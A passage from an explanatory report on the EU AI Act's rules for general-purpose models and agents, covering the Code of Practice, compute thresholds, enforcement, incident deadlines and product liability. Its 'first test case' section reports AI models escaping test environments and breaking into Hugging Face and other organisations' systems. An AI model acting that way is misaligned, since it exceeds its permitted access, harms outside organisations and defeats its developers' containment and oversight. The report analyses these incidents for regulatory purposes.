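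Outsiders can see little of how well the signatories comply. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive information. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. This is useful as a statement of intent, but it is the company's own account.

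The AI Office can see much more. It sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026 and added questions on Article 55 for providers whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office does not appear to have published a judgement on any company's framework or model report by 6 December. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

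### Does an open-ended agent have an intended purpose?

The high-risk rules depend on what the provider intends a system to do, but the user of an open-ended agent decides what it does with each instruction. Suppose the hotel's manager gives the purchasing agent 30 applications for a front-desk job and asks for the best three. If the software company has clearly excluded recruitment from the agent's intended uses, the hotel may have become the provider of a high-risk system. The manager is unlikely to know this, and nobody will have tested the agent for bias against the applicants.

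The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems already address agents that their makers advertise for any use. The disclosure and systemic-risk duties don't depend on the stated purpose.

These replies cover dishonest marketing and catastrophic risks better than they cover the hotel's applicants. The developer's model report might show that criminals cannot use the model to attack a power grid, but this does not help an applicant whom the agent ranked last because of her age. No such report exists if the underlying model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it. The Commission could reduce the gap by expecting providers to make their agents recognise and refuse the uses that the providers exclude. Agents would miss some cases, but the manager would at least learn from a refusal that there is a problem.

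### Who decides how much systemic risk is acceptable?

Vehicle law suggests a figure for deaths per hour of driving, but the Code sets no such figure for systemic risk. Each company defines its own risk tiers and criteria. Suppose two developers test similar models on 100 simulated cyberattacks, and both models succeed in 35. The first developer requires stronger safeguards at 20 or more successes, and the second at 50 or more. The second can release its model without stronger safeguards, even if it adds a safety margin of ten, because 45 is still below its limit. Both developers may be following the Code if they can justify their limits.

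Supporters reply that companies must commit themselves in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that a company has to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it wants to release a model, which leaves it less discretion when commercial pressure is greatest. The company must also justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can compare the two developers' frameworks and ask why one limit is so much higher.

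Committing to a limit in advance is better than deciding when the time comes, but companies can still revise their frameworks. If a new model scored 55, the second developer could try to raise its limit to 70. It would have to record the change and its reasons, and the revised framework would still have to be at least state of the art. Whether these requirements stop the developer depends on how closely the AI Office examines its explanation.

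The AI Office also needs to know whether the scores are right. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Outside evaluators and random samples help, but the developer chooses the evaluators and runs the software that produces the samples. The AI Office would have much better evidence if it could repeat a few of the tests itself.

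### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Compute measures how much work went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Some designs use only a small part of the model for each token. If the hypothetical model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, its main training run would take about 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵, though it might not be ten times less capable. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for the same abilities. If they halved it, next year's version would take 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold.

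The threshold can also cover too many models. Systemic risk is by definition specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be ordinary now. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the threshold might soon no longer be suitable. One company can release several models above the threshold, so tens of such models do not necessarily mean tens of providers, but smaller firms could face duties meant for the largest.

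France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's drafters, also supports a revision. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models from the duties, but it would also make a dangerous but efficient model easier to miss.

The best argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and so has time to prepare a framework and find evaluators. Capability tests come later, and their results depend on who runs them and how hard they try. Providers can also contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models that it misses. Under Recital 111, in the edition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission should adjust the threshold as methods and hardware improve, and add benchmarks of capability. These are good arguments as long as the Commission uses its powers, but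 it has not changed the threshold even though the technology has advanced.

Agents make the problem worse, because their abilities also depend on the compute they use after training. The purchasing agent's developer could let the model work on a problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes, or run 1,000 copies at once, without adding to the training total. The Code requires signatories to take this extra compute into account and to update the model report if it materially changes the model's capabilities. But these commitments cover only models that are already above the threshold or that the Commission has designated.

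## Who enforces the rules, and who pays when an autonomous system does harm?

The Commission's AI Office supervises the model behind the hotel's purchasing agent, while a national authority supervises the agent itself. Neither can make a company compensate someone the agent has harmed, so victims have to rely on liability law. That law is about to change, because member states must adopt a new EU directive on defective products by 9 December 2026.

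### The AI Office and the national authorities

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (EP Think Tank, the blog of the European Parliament's research service, 2026). Three bodies share supervision of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The examples in the table are illustrative.

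| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An assistant that the model's own developer sells | AI Office |
| An AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A purchasing agent that another company builds on the model | National authority |
| Hiring software from a specialist firm | National authority |
| A translation tool that an EU agency uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

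The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive authority over the systems in the second and third rows. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office receives the serious incident reports for these systems and, with some exceptions, is responsible for their conformity assessments. It can also inspect companies remotely or on site, and charge them for its costs if it finds that they broke the rules.

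Centralisation makes sense for a chatbot that works the same way in every country, since authorities in the 27 member states might otherwise reach different conclusions about it. But it also concentrates the work in a small office. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, but its members also have their ordinary jobs to do.

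The split can also keep investigators from getting evidence they need. If hiring software built on another company's model discriminates, the national authority can examine the software but may be unable to find out how the model works. For high-risk systems, the Act lets the authority ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

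### Powers over models, and the fines behind them

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access, including to the source code if necessary.

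The Commission can also require changes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these range from complying with a neglected duty to withdrawing the model from the market. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. This could bring faster results than a fine, but it would leave open whether the provider broke the rules.

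A model provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% of that is only €3 million. Refusing an information request is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so a provider cannot safely keep silent to avoid a larger fine.

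The same limits apply to most breaches of the rules on AI systems, including the transparency duties and, later, the high-risk requirements. The maximum for prohibited practices is higher, at €35 million or 7%. Giving an authority misleading information about a system can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. Small companies pay no more than the lower amount in each pair.

In March 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for cases against model providers. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) highlights the broad access powers and structured rights of defence.

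### How quickly must a company report an incident?

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems. For the most capable models, the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines in days.

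| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under the Code, the developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

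The Code's reporting deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If an agent shuts down a hospital's network on Monday and the model's developer finds out on Thursday, the developer has until Saturday to report the incident. A developer that monitors its model poorly may therefore report an incident well after it happens without missing a deadline, though it may be breaking its other commitments.

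So far, only the duties on models have any practical effect, because Article 73 applies to little until the first high-risk rules start in December 2027.

Neither set of deadlines covers near misses. If a supervisor stops a surgical robot a centimetre from an artery, nobody is hurt and Article 73 requires no report. Vehicle law is stricter, because manufacturers also have to report events such as a car driving outside its design domain. A similar rule for other autonomous systems would let authorities see a pattern before someone died, but they would have many more reports to read.

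### The first test case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September. Soares also reports that, by the Commission's account, OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May. If that escape was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report it.

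The Commission has publicly confirmed only part of what followed. In speeches on 9 and 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent developers requests for information. The topics included security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen named no company in the second speech, given in Dublin.

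On 25 November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients of requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The panel had contributed questions to the requests. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

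Other details come from unnamed sources or press reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies. According to a blog summary of the report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January.

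A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". That was still the position on the afternoon of 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) summarised the case in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not announced any proceedings, and opening them would not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

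### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore clearly does not apply to these activities. In his view, the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because it escaped.

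An anonymous Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why regulators should care about a test that goes wrong, but it has little support in the Act's text. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has released a model, not on what the model does. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition.

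The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The Commission told Soares that these duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the breach may be evidence that the company assessed the danger or contained the model poorly, even if the breach is not itself an offence. Bloomberg's sources described much the same theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

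This argument is strongest if the escaped model later went on sale, or was a version of a model that had already gone on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a company that sells one version could hardly claim that the Act doesn't cover another version still in its laboratory.

The argument is weaker for a model that never leaves the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI trained that model separately from those it sells, the Commission would have to show that internal use alone can bring a model under the Act.

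*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that could support applying it to internal deployment, along with objections to them. On one reading, a company puts a system into service when it makes it available for its own use in the EU. A coding agent that a laboratory's engineers in Dublin used every day would then be in service, even if no customer could buy it. An agent used only in California would be harder to cover, because the Act's definition refers to use in the EU. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, also reads the research exemption as ending with any deployment, internal or external.

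Under the Commission's guidelines, some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A recital in the Act limits this to processes that are essential to providing others with a product or service, or that affect people's rights. Using a model to write the code for a commercial chatbot might count, but only testing a model for hacking skills probably would not. A separate exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research might also cover the tested model.

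The companies also have a defence based on timing. OpenAI disclosed its breach before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply. The duties had applied for almost a year by then (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but a court might not allow a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose one. The Commission could avoid this problem by examining what the companies have done since August, which its questions partly cover.

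On the published facts, a case about poor risk assessment for models on sale looks reasonable, though one that treats the escape itself as an infringement looks weak. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions", because the Act is product legislation. If the Court of Justice agreed with Scannell, the Commission could supervise a dangerous model only after its release, even though the summer's incidents happened during testing.

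Even a clear win might not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a provider can tell regulators it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He suggests specifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

### Compensation under the new product liability directive

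Fines go to public budgets, so an injured person needs a separate claim to get compensation. In 2020 the Commission examined how the opacity of AI systems could leave victims unable to prove what went wrong. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, addresses this problem for products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law it replaces. Member states must write the directive into national law, so victims in a country that misses the deadline for doing so may have to wait for the new rights.

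Liability under the directive is strict. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

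Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or as a download, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data they use professionally. Only individuals can claim. If the purchasing agent orders 10,000 towels instead of 100, the hotel gets nothing under the directive, because it is a company and has lost only money. The directive also does not help organisations whose systems an escaped agent has entered. They have to rely on contracts or national rules about fault.

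### One claim, step by step

Suppose a delivery robot driving along a pavement at dusk in June 2028 knocks down a pedestrian, Marta, who breaks her wrist. A Korean company made the robot, a Dutch company imported it in 2027, and a local courier firm operates it. The manufacturer installed a software update a month before the accident.

Marta can sue the manufacturer or, to avoid a lawsuit in Korea, the importer, which is liable in the same way. She claims €3,000 for treatment, €8,000 for lost wages, €6,000 for pain and suffering (where national law allows it), €800 for her phone and €200 for recovering her private photos, a total of €18,000.

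She has a witness's video but doesn't know what happened inside the robot. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

Suppose the documents show that the old software missed 2 in every 10,000 pedestrians at dusk, and the updated software misses 30. If the robot hit Marta because it failed to detect her, there is roughly a 28 in 30 chance, or 93%, that the old software would have detected her. That is strong evidence that the updated software was defective and that the defect contributed to the accident.

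Marta may not need the calculation. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, and driving into a pedestrian in plain view probably qualifies. It must also presume one if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Postponing the high-risk rules therefore also weakens some victims' claims, because nobody can rely on a breach of those rules until they apply. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, Marta only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

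The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The defence that the robot was safe when it went on sale in 2027 fails because the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. The defence that science could not have revealed the defect at the time, which some countries may exclude, would also fail because an ordinary test at dusk revealed the problem.

If the courier firm had also ignored a warning to clean the robot's camera, the defendant would still owe Marta the full amount and could try to recover a share from the firm. Her own carelessness can reduce her compensation. If she was looking at her phone and the court found her 20% responsible, she would receive €14,400.

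A victim has three years to sue from when she knows about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. Where machinery law requires the robot's safety data to be recorded, the data must remain available for only one year. A victim who waits two years to see a lawyer could lose the best evidence while her claim is still valid.

### The liability proposal that the Commission withdrew

Product liability does not help Marta if the robot worked properly but the courier firm used it carelessly, for example by sending it out in snow against the instructions. She would have to prove the firm's fault under national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in certain cases, required them to presume that a company's fault had caused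 the AI's output.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the proposal, called this a strategic mistake that would leave companies facing different national rules. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made a third law unnecessary.

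Industry's argument is good for physical injuries, where Marta's claim against the manufacturer is already easier than it would have been under the 1985 law. The proposal would also have helped less than its name suggests, because victims would still have had to establish that someone was at fault.

The withdrawal of the AI liability directive matters more for harms that the product liability directive does not cover, above all discrimination. If hiring software wrongly ranks a woman last, she has no injury or damaged property to claim for. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, but it gives her no general right to see how the employer chose. The withdrawn directive would have let a court order the disclosure of evidence about the software. Her access to that evidence now depends mostly on the procedural law of the country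 where she applied for the job.
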